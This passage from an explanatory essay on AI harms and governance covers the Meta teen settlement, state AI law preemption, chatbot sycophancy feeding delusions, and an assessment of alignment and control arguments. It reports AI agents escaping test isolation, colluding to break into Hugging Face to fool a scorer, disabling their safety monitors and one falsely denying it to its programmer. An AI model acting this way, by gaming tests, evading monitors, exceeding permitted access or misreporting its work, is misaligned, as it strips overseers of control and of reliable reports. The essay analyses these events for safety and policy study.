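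Meta can easily afford the deal. PPC Land puts the guaranteed payments at $12.19 billion and the maximum at $17.21 billion, mostly spread over ten years. The guaranteed payments come to about $1.2 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue. Their total is less than Meta projected it would earn in 2024 alone from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The time limits may matter more to Meta than the payments, because its income depends on use, which the limits directly reduce.

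The deal also leaves a lot unchanged. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* points out that teenagers will still get the personalised feed by default, with a reminder four times a year that they can switch it off. Few people use optional protections. Meta's internal data showed that adoption of some safety tools was below 2% among young users, and that less than 1% of young users in the US were enrolled in parental supervision. ChatGPT's parental alerts may have the same problem, because they also work only if families sign up.

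It is too early to know whether the new limits will make teenagers better off. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, objects that the settlement "allows Meta to define harm", according to Fortune's *You only get like two hours of alcohol* (2026). The auditor should help, but its recommendations don't bind Meta, and the public will see only summaries of its reports. Florida stayed out of the settlement because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak, according to Newsday.

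The agreement doesn't cover Meta's AI chatbots, so it would do nothing about another chatbot like "Big sis Billie". New Mexico, which won its own case against Meta, got protections that cover the chatbots.

The most unusual terms depend on Meta's rivals. If competitors such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms, Meta will pay about $5 billion more, halve the daily limit to one hour and extend the night block. Meta (2026) publicly urged both to join, arguing that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. That is true, but Meta also benefits if its competitors face the same limits, so holding one company liable can lead it to lobby for rules that bind them all.

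Settlements can also go further than laws. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some observers doubt the US Constitution would have allowed a legislature or court to impose the same terms. A company that refuses to settle might therefore avoid those terms.

Of the eight cases, the states' suits against OpenAI are the most like the Meta case, since they also have public plaintiffs and a rich defendant. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers won't get the five to seven years that social media companies had. But 48 states took almost three years to get this result from Meta, and Kenyan moderators and Uber drivers have no plaintiff as strong as the states.

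### The federal effort to override state AI laws

Most American protections in these cases come from the states, and the Trump administration has spent the past year trying to override state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules could displace laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law without Congress.

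The effort may still have had some effect. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's broad 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it before any court had ruled. EPIC says the new version, which relies mostly on notices, removes many safety and testing requirements. Colorado had already delayed the original law, so the state might have weakened it even without the lawsuits. Other states were still increasingly regulating AI by June, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

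Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, which makes a sweeping override of state AI laws less likely. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave alone general consumer law, protections for minors, and rules for the businesses and people who use AI.

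On 19 November Trahan proposed going further by making the federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep stronger ones. But Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. For now, the most likely outcome seems to be a stalemate that leaves state laws in force.

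The FRONTIER Act would probably leave in place most of the state protections in these cases, because the states suing Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI rely largely on general consumer law, and the rules for children's chatbots protect minors. Protections for adults with delusions are at greater risk, because states might be unable to require outside audits of whether chatbots encourage delusions, or reports when they do.

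Companies fairly object to following fifty sets of rules, since a developer can't easily train a different model for each state. A strong national law would solve this without weakening anyone's protection. Trahan's minimum would be better for users than a full override, but it would leave companies facing much of the variation between states that they object to.

### Causes that several cases share

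In some of the cases, a plausible cause of the harm is that the company earns more when people use its product more. Most of the companion apps that researchers tested sometimes manipulated users who tried to leave, X celebrated record engagement while Grok was generating undressed images of strangers, and Meta kept selling advertisements to suspected fraudsters. The link is weaker for GPT-4o, because OpenAI trained it on users' approval, which isn't the same as revenue. Removing the profit motive would not prevent all such harms, since the Dutch tax authority had no users to keep and still harmed tens of thousands of families.

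The people who might have stopped the harm often couldn't see it. Parents rarely see a child's private chats, Dutch civil servants received risk scores without reasons, and confidentiality agreements keep data workers quiet. Companies can see more. OpenAI, for example, already had classifiers that could have detected the flattery in Allan Brooks's chats.

Inadequate tests contributed to at least three cases. ChatGPT's protections weakened over long conversations, OpenAI had no sycophancy test for its April update, and Amsterdam's corrected model looked fair on old applications but not on new ones. Grok's failure was much simpler, and asking Grok to put a stranger in a bikini would have revealed it.

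In all eight cases, much of the harm fell on people with little power to change the system. This is partly because the cases are about vulnerable people, so the pattern alone proves little. Britain's refund rule gives better evidence, because the firms that had been receiving the most scam money for their size sharply reduced the amount once they had to share the cost of refunds.

### Differences that affect the solution

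Fraudsters and many of Grok's users meant to deceive or humiliate someone, so criminal law has a role in those cases. Nobody at OpenAI wanted Brooks to believe he had broken the internet's encryption, and the threat of jail would not have helped engineers work out how to prevent that. Uber's case falls between these. The company deliberately separated fares from pay, but that doesn't show that it meant to hurt drivers.

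The number of companies involved also matters. One company could have stopped the Grok images with a single decision. A voice-clone scam may involve a software firm, a social network, a telephone company and a bank, each of which can blame the others. Meta and Sama similarly dispute responsibility. Britain avoided this problem by making the banks pay victims without first working out who was most to blame. This approach is crude, but victims get their money sooner.

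Most of the new safeguards on chatbots and social media protect children, which makes sense because adults have a stronger claim to make their own choices. But Wongbandue and Brooks were adults, as were several of the people whose deaths led to suits against OpenAI.

Better technology would help most with chatbots, since GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o. Existing technology would have been enough for Grok, because its rivals already refused the same requests. In fraud, better models help scammers as well as banks. A more accurate risk model would have sent fewer honest Dutch parents for checks, but it would have left the all-or-nothing repayment rule in place. Uber's software may already do what Uber wants, and a better version could find the lowest pay that drivers will accept more accurately. In Nairobi, better models could take over the most disturbing work, but the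 workers could lose their jobs as a result.

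## What weak safeguards suggest about control of AI models

Some developers have made their chatbots much less likely to endorse delusions. The AI-risk writers Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expected this improvement but don't find it reassuring. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that AI more capable than humans would wipe out humanity, because developers can't reliably give an AI the aims they intend. They see chatbots that feed delusions as early evidence of that problem.

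### Soares and Yudkowsky's argument

Soares and Yudkowsky's *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), an online supplement to the book, makes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Chatbots can say that feeding a person's delusions is wrong, and can describe how to avoid it.
2. They feed delusions anyway.
3. Their developers tried to stop this, under public pressure, and did not fully succeed.
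4. So training does not reliably produce the aims that developers intend.

Soares and Yudkowsky care about the gap between what developers wanted and what they got. Health Tech World's *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert* (2025) reports that Soares made the same point about Adam Raine's death and argued that a small gap matters more as an AI gets smarter. He and Yudkowsky explicitly reject the inference that AI will do larger harms later because it does small ones now, and they point out that chatbots have also done a lot of good, such as helping with diagnoses that had stumped doctors.

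Soares and Yudkowsky illustrate the argument with an imaginary man called John, who agrees that it is harmful to flatter people close to psychosis but regularly tells such friends that they are geniuses uncovering important secrets. Soares and Yudkowsky would urge people not to give John great power, whatever his reasons for doing this and however helpful he is to everyone else. His conduct would be bad even if his friends were going to become ill anyway, so the argument doesn't depend on whether chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people.

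The comparison has a weakness, because readers will naturally assume John can tell which of his friends are unwell. A chatbot might be able to describe a delusion but fail to recognise one 200 messages into a conversation. Nobody should give great power to a John who can't tell, either. But the difference between failing to recognise illness and having the wrong aims matters for predicting what later AI will do. As systems get more capable, they usually make fewer recognition mistakes, while wrong aims become more dangerous.

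### Whether chatbots can tell

Allan Brooks's case fits both readings. Gemini rejected his theory in a new conversation but went along with it when continuing his conversation with ChatGPT. Gemini could evidently judge the theory correctly, so the ChatGPT conversation either made the problem harder to detect or influenced the response more than that judgement did.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026), which scored how well six models intervened for a user's safety, gives some evidence of a recognition problem. After a model had accepted the user's view for at least four turns in a row, its score averaged about 0.24 for delusional users and 0.60 for distressed users. Accepting a delusion may stop a model from detecting that the user needs help, but accepting a distressed user's view does not seem to.

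Many chatbots feed delusions, but they differ too much to be judged as a group. In one study, 73% to 81% of the open-source models' emotionally supportive replies to delusional users also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with less than 5% for the two proprietary models. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models with the same 30-message script, in which a simulated user gradually became psychotic, and found four patterns of response, each harmful in a different way.

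### How hard developers tried

The least certain premise is that developers tried to stop the behaviour. OpenAI certainly made some effort. Its published rules for its models include "don't be sycophantic", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Soares and Yudkowsky also quote GPT-4o's standing instructions from before and after OpenAI rewrote them in April 2025. OpenAI first told the model to try to "match the user's vibe", and later to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The old wording slightly weakens their case, because a model that matches a user's grandiosity is partly following that instruction.

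They also quote OpenAI's August 2025 announcement of GPT-5, in which the company reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. By its own measure, a few months of work had cut the rate by more than half.

But OpenAI also wanted to keep users satisfied, and it acknowledged in the same announcement that they can be less satisfied with a less sycophantic model. When users found GPT-5 cold, OpenAI made it warmer and had it use phrases like "good question" more often, though internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. OpenAI also brought GPT-4o back for paying users, which it probably would not have done if it considered sycophancy an emergency.

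Later models are still sycophantic. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) tested eight of them in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Another model played a user who pressed for an unjustified answer over five messages. For example, a team lead with no evidence might want a complaint to say that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The models failed in 26% to 64% of the sycophancy scenarios. These rates are not comparable with OpenAI's 6%, because *FIGS* is a much harder test. The researchers wrote two drafts of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that another model had already failed. About two-thirds of the failures were fairly minor.

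The researchers then repeated the test with an instruction to put accuracy first. They also gave some models a balanced instruction that asked for accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows how often two of the models failed by being sycophantic and how often by being cold, which mostly meant ignoring or misrepresenting the user's feelings.

| Instruction | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold |
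|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy instruction removed nearly 90% of both models' sycophantic failures. This supports the claim that chatbots can tell the difference, since only the instruction had changed. It also suggests that developers have a good deal of control over what a model does, if they are willing to make it less pleasant. The balanced instruction avoided most of that loss of pleasantness, but the researchers had tuned it to their own scoring rules, so it might do worse elsewhere.

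### Removing the symptom or the cause

Soares and Yudkowsky predicted that companies would patch their models to feed users' delusions less, but leave the cause in place. They think training gives a model a "brittle" stand-in for the aim its developers intended. For instance, a model trained to help people might instead pursue whatever people approve of. A patch would hide this in one setting, and it would then appear in another.

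The prediction looks right so far, but it was an easy one to make, because companies naturally work first on the faults that make the news. The argument could also become impossible to refute, because people can take continued feeding of delusions by chatbots as evidence that developers have failed to control them, and an end to it as evidence that developers have merely hidden the problem.

Developers can decide in advance what would show that they have removed the cause of a model's flattery and not just suppressed the symptom. If the model no longer tends to flatter, it should be honest without special instructions, even in situations its developer never trained or tested it for. Flattery should return in unfamiliar settings if the developer only suppressed the symptom.

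The evidence leans towards suppression. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, which almost never endorsed a delusion in their main test, showed more delusional behaviour when they gave it more of the earlier conversation. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models in agent-like set-ups, where they repeatedly reconsidered and refined an answer. Sycophancy rose by an average of 12.8 percentage points compared with a single exchange, and accuracy fell by 6.3 points. More capable models sometimes drifted further, the opposite of what we would expect if the problem were only poor recognition. Pulipaka and colleagues say that no training method has yet been shown to fix sycophancy, and cite experiments in which even carefully filtered training data produced it.

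However, training that only partly removed flattery would produce much the same results, since almost any trained behaviour weakens in unfamiliar conditions. A better test would be to train a model against flattery in only a few subjects, such as mathematics and coding, and see whether it also became more honest about a user's marriage or business plan. If it did, and stayed honest over long conversations, that would be real evidence against Soares and Yudkowsky.

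### Whether companies chose agreeable chatbots

In their lawsuits, states argue instead that chatbots are agreeable because this keeps customers. Florida alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to increase use and subscription revenue, according to the Miami Herald. The state also claims that constant affirmation pushes users to pay for premium versions (Quartz, 2026). If they are right, the failure comes mainly from incentives and is weaker evidence about whether developers could control a model if they wanted to.

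Differences between companies support this explanation. Psychologists and psychiatrists in New York and London tested five models with the same simulated user, "Lee", who gradually came to believe that the world was a computer simulation. Dupré reports in *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds* that GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 did badly. When Lee saw something wrong in the mirror, Grok advised driving an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backwards. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did much better, and seemed to get safer as the conversation went on. Luke Nicholls, who led the study, concludes that reinforcing delusions is "preventable" and reflects companies' choices. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 56 conversations, in which GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did in the ordinary ChatGPT interface.

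If one company's model succeeds on a test, other companies could probably match it on that test. But a good patch would give the same result, so the success doesn't show that anyone can reliably give a model the aims they intend. Nicholls also warns that future models may behave in new and unpredictable ways.

Commercial incentives and poor control can both explain the failures of the same model. *Healthy AI relationships as a microcosm* argues that feeding delusions is in one sense a success, because it looks like a by-product of training chatbots to be enthusiastic and friendly. OpenAI chose to reward replies that users liked and tolerated flattery for months, and it had a commercial reason to do both. But it is very unlikely that anyone there wanted ChatGPT to tell a mechanic that he was the "spark bearer" in a war between darkness and light, as happened in one case Soares and Yudkowsky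 describe. Poor control explains why rewarding approval had effects that OpenAI did not foresee.

The lawsuits may help separate the two. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. The premise that OpenAI tried to prevent these delusions will look much weaker if documents show that staff predicted them and managers released the model anyway, and stronger if they show that staff were surprised and struggled for months to fix the problem.

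### How far the evidence should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives a rough sense of how much these failures should change a reader's view of developers' control over models. Suppose the reader starts out thinking it equally likely that control is unreliable or that it is sound but neglected. Using probabilities invented for illustration, persistent failures like these are 90% likely if control is unreliable and 60% likely if it is sound but neglected, because neglect also leads to failures. The reader's probability that control is unreliable then rises from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

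That is only ten percentage points above 50%. A reader who started at 10% would end up at 14%. Someone who thinks OpenAI tried very hard should put the probability of these failures under sound control below 60%, since a company that neglected nothing should have prevented most of them. If that probability were 30%, a reader who started at 50% would end up at 75%. The argument's strength therefore depends heavily on how hard developers tried.

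Ten people misled by GPT-4o are mostly one piece of evidence because they all used the same model, so each additional story should count for less than the first. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the one in the first example, would turn even odds into about 58 to 1, but ten stories about GPT-4o should change the odds much less.

GPT-5.4's low rate of endorsing delusions is evidence in the other direction. Suppose such an improvement is 50% likely if control is unreliable, because patches sometimes work, and 80% likely if control is sound and a company has started to use it. The reader's probability that control is unreliable would then fall from 60% to 48%, slightly below where the reader began.

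### AI agents that plan over days

One could object that a flattering chatbot is weak evidence about the systems Soares and Yudkowsky fear, which would pursue a goal over a long period and resist attempts to stop them. The two writers partly concede this, noting that ChatGPT does not, for example, persuade a hedge fund manager to pay vulnerable people to chat with it more.

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks, now provide more direct evidence. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, agents that were supposed to be isolated found ways to communicate, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), by one of the outside investigators, reports that 1,200 agents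 communicated and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They were trying to cheat on the test. Most already had the right answers, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had got them, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it.

Some of the agents behaved rather like John. One reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but continued after another agent told it to. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

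A desire to please customers does not easily explain this behavior. No customer asked for it, the extra cheating did not improve the agents' scores, and the response delayed OpenAI's research at significant cost. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed forbidden parts of the system during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced the probing. Commercial motives may still have played an indirect part, since companies want agents that keep working on hard problems. Of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, 93% had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

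Neglect also played a large part. OpenAI had not applied many of the protections it gives its customers. In a later test, ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made the models less likely to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning a model writes as it works, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not understand how serious the problem was.

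Controlling an AI involves giving it the right aims and restraining it if its aims are wrong. The July incident is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's training failed to give these agents the right aims. It is much weaker evidence about restraint, because OpenAI had left much of it switched off. But restraint may get harder. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that securing test environments by itself is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motivations will look for new holes.

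Cotra also wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. This is a personal judgement and hard to test, and the agents were neither well coordinated nor trying hard to hide from people. Still, they pursued an unintended goal together for days, which rebuts much of the objection that current AI can't do such things. For a reader who has already taken the July incident into account, the chatbot evidence from GPT-4o is only a small further reason to change their mind.

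The problem affects more than one company. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's own reports in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR can't rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or kept private. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI rated two newly published cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

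After the July incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of agents. In October, two agents doing internal coding jobs disabled or weakened monitoring systems, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). One, which had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. The other removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI does not know whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or were inclined to evade monitoring. Excessive obedience explains the first case fairly well, but it does not explain the false denial well, and that could have been a mistake. If an agent can remove its monitor during a routine coding job, developers cannot yet rely on that monitor to restrain an agent with the wrong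 aims.

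## What weak safeguards suggest about companies and governments

Reliable methods of controlling AI would help only if companies used them and governments made sure they did. A second argument linking present harms to later catastrophe is that companies and governments have repeatedly failed to prevent harms that are limited in scale and fairly easy to see, so they seem unlikely to prevent extreme, hidden ones.

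### The track-record argument

Idaho comes close to making this argument in court. Its complaint against OpenAI, quoted in Fortune, blames the company's recklessness for "lost loved ones", cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The passage treats harm to users and danger to everyone as results of the same corporate behaviour. This is only an allegation, and Idaho doesn't have to prove anything about collapse to win a consumer-protection case. OpenAI replies that it is reviewing its "misaligned models" and has found nothing close to the July break-in at Hugging Face.

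*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) gives a reason to expect both kinds of failure. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic in August 2026 to join METR, argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because it would lose too much by falling behind, and expects "much worse to come" if this continues. Benton's evidence is about AI agents that hacked or deceived outsiders, not about distressed users, but the same pressure could explain why OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying customers.

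The argument assumes, mostly correctly, that visible harms are easier to prevent than hidden ones. Companies in the eight cases acted within days when the harm was public, but took much longer when it happened in private chats. They have even less to react to when a danger is hidden. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests.

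The argument also assumes that failure at one task predicts failure at the other. Whether it does depends on why the institution failed. The Dutch tax authority's treatment of parents is poor evidence about whether OpenAI can contain an AI agent, since the two organisations have different staff and incentives. OpenAI's treatment of its users is better evidence, especially if the same managers made the same trade-off between safety and speed.

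### What the AI Safety Index can show

If the argument is right, companies that handle present harms badly should also be worse prepared for extreme ones. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough check. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. For the summer edition, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including Current Harms and Existential Safety. Existential Safety covers how well companies are preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The table converts the letter grades to points on the index's own scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

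| Company | Current Harms | Points | Existential Safety | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 2.7 | D+ | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.0 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.0 | D | 1.0 |
| Meta | D- | 0.7 | F | 0 |
| Z.ai | C- | 1.7 | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | 1.7 | F | 0 |
| xAI | F | 0 | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | D- | 0.7 | F | 0 |
| Mistral | F | 0 | F | 0 |

The correlation between companies' points for Existential Safety and Current Harms is about 0.75, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The same three companies score best in both categories. If the grades were unrelated, the chance of this would be about 1 in 84.

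However, nine companies are too few to measure a correlation precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Six of the nine are tied at zero for Existential Safety, so the result mostly reflects a gap between three large American developers and the other six companies. Among those six, companies with better records on current harms scored no higher on Existential Safety. Z.ai, for example, got the same F as xAI.

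The two sets of grades also come from the same panel, although not every member graded every area. A reviewer who generally trusts Anthropic might grade it higher in both. The panel also relied mainly on public information, so a company that publishes more gives reviewers more to credit. The index's separate grade for Information Sharing has a correlation of about 0.97 with Existential Safety, which is higher than the correlation between Current Harms and Existential Safety. Companies that share more may be more careful about extreme risks, or the panel may just have been able to see more of what they do.

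The biggest problem is what the index counts as a current harm. Four of the nine indicators are standard safety benchmarks. Others cover watermarks, privacy, military work, and whether customers can remove a model's protections by training it further. Only one, on major incidents and how companies responded, directly covers cases like Adam Raine's. The Future of Life Institute quotes one of its reviewers, who called the category "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and admits that it probably understates the damage. So the 0.75 is weak evidence on whether companies that hurt their users also endanger everyone else.

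### The weakened pledges to pause

Companies' promises about extreme risks are more relevant than these grades. Several companies had pledged to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds, whatever their competitors did. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped these pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that this voluntary system began to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

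Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have endorsed the option of an industry-wide slowdown or pause. It would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

These conditions are defensible, because if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones take the lead. Meta reasoned similarly when it agreed to stricter limits for teenagers only if TikTok and YouTube accepted them too. But the old pledges were valuable because they didn't depend on what anyone else did.

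*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an argument between Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive. Calvin complains, among other things, that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop. Amodei says the change was necessary for flexibility, and lists things Anthropic did for safety at commercial cost, such as delaying its Mythos model.

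Companies have also slowed down without a pledge. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents with AI agents in 2026. This shows that commercial pressure doesn't always stop companies from slowing down. But they acted after agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and in most of the eight cases the response also came after the harm.

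### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A few outsiders have examined how a company handles extreme risks, and their reviews are better evidence of this than the company's record with users. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting on aims that nobody intended. Their best guess was that the risk in July 2026 was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

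A weak safeguard can seem adequate until it is tested by someone or something capable of defeating it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the models' limits, and its first claim is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It considers severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely". If a model did have such misalignment, the company claims only to be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

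This sort of reassurance becomes outdated as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that in 2025 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. In its latest report, the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is now developing its systems twice as quickly as last year.

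METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reporting on the risk that AI could automate research and make progress too fast to manage. It concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). In November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

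These reviews have limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call theirs "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its November work, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, which may well be true, was that the details could help other developers move faster. Without those details, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

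The reviews support the track-record argument's conclusion but not its reasoning. Anthropic has the best Current Harms grade of the nine companies, but METR still doubts its protections against extreme risk, so someone who judged those protections by that grade would have been too optimistic.

### Whether companies guard extreme risks better

Airlines mishandle around six bags for every thousand passengers, yet fatal crashes are extremely rare. Losing a suitcase doesn't suggest that an airline's planes are likely to crash, because airlines put far more effort into preventing crashes. AI companies might likewise tolerate chatbots that flatter users but take great care to prevent their systems from helping anyone make biological weapons.

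Some evidence supports this. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has very strong biological safeguards and has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. An AI company also has more to lose from a pandemic than from one bad conversation, and a request for help with a known pathogen is probably easier to recognise than a slowly developing delusion.

However, ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic raised its past risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. This doesn't mean that anyone exploited the gap. But even a company that took this danger seriously and spent money to guard against it went most of a year without noticing that part of the protection was missing.

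The index also provides no evidence that companies do better on extreme risks. Seven of the nine scored lower on Existential Safety than on Current Harms, and the other two got an F in both. The panel may have applied a tougher standard to a problem that nobody has solved, and Axios notes that several of its members are well known for their concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objects that the index penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safety controls. Even allowing for these objections, a D+ is far below the standard of an airline.

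Airlines also became safe under conditions that AI companies don't yet face. Independent investigators examine every serious crash, regulators can ground a whole type of aircraft, and airlines learned from decades of accidents that each killed at most a few hundred people.

Governments have sometimes moved quickly on extreme risks, acting before a disaster when they thought national security was at stake. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, and later applied similar restrictions to an OpenAI model, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the department used export controls, which Congress didn't design for judging whether a model is safe, and users had Fable 5 back by July. By contrast, New York's rules for companion chatbots took effect 21 months after Sewell Setzer died.

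### Regulating after the harm

Societies often regulate a technology late and still succeed. Congress passed the first major federal law on car safety in 1966, after more than a million Americans had died on the roads, and deaths per mile driven have since fallen by more than three-quarters. The government's poor record in 1960 did not mean it would never make cars safer.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a reason to expect something similar with AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. A new capability has little effect until people build products on it and organisations change how they work to use them, which happens slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Societies would therefore have time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments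 to concentrate on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, and think familiar methods such as monitoring and restricting what a system can access will help a great deal.

The protections came late, but some of them worked. British banks cut fraud once they had to share the cost of refunds, and OpenAI's newer models endorse delusions far less often than its older ones.

The view is less convincing for systems that are dangerous before anyone adopts them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing at OpenAI, so slow adoption by hospitals or banks could not have prevented the attack. Forecasts of slow progress have also become less credible. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) argued that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at a technician's level. Sixteen months later, METR was assessing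 how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic.

A society also has to survive its mistakes to learn from them. Suppose safeguards have a 90% chance of stopping each dangerous episode, and ten episodes occur independently. The chance of stopping all ten is about 35% (0.9^10). Stopping 90% of episodes is a respectable record for bank fraud, because the bank can refund victims and fix the fault. If any single episode could kill most of humanity, a 65% chance of at least one failure is intolerable. Safeguards would have to stop 99% of episodes to raise the chance of stopping all ten to 90%.

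Liability has a similar problem, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) unofficially counts around 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI, and argues that bankruptcy is now a real possibility. If a moderate disaster would already ruin a company, it has no further financial reason to prevent a much worse one. Lawmakers can require insurance or set rules in advance, but they have usually failed to act before harm occurs.

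Much depends on whether smaller accidents come before a major one. The Hugging Face break-in was a useful warning because it was alarming and killed nobody. If AI systems become dangerous gradually, there may be more warnings like it, and companies may learn from them as airlines did. But there may be no such warning if a capable system hides its aims until it can no longer be stopped.

### Many small harms adding up

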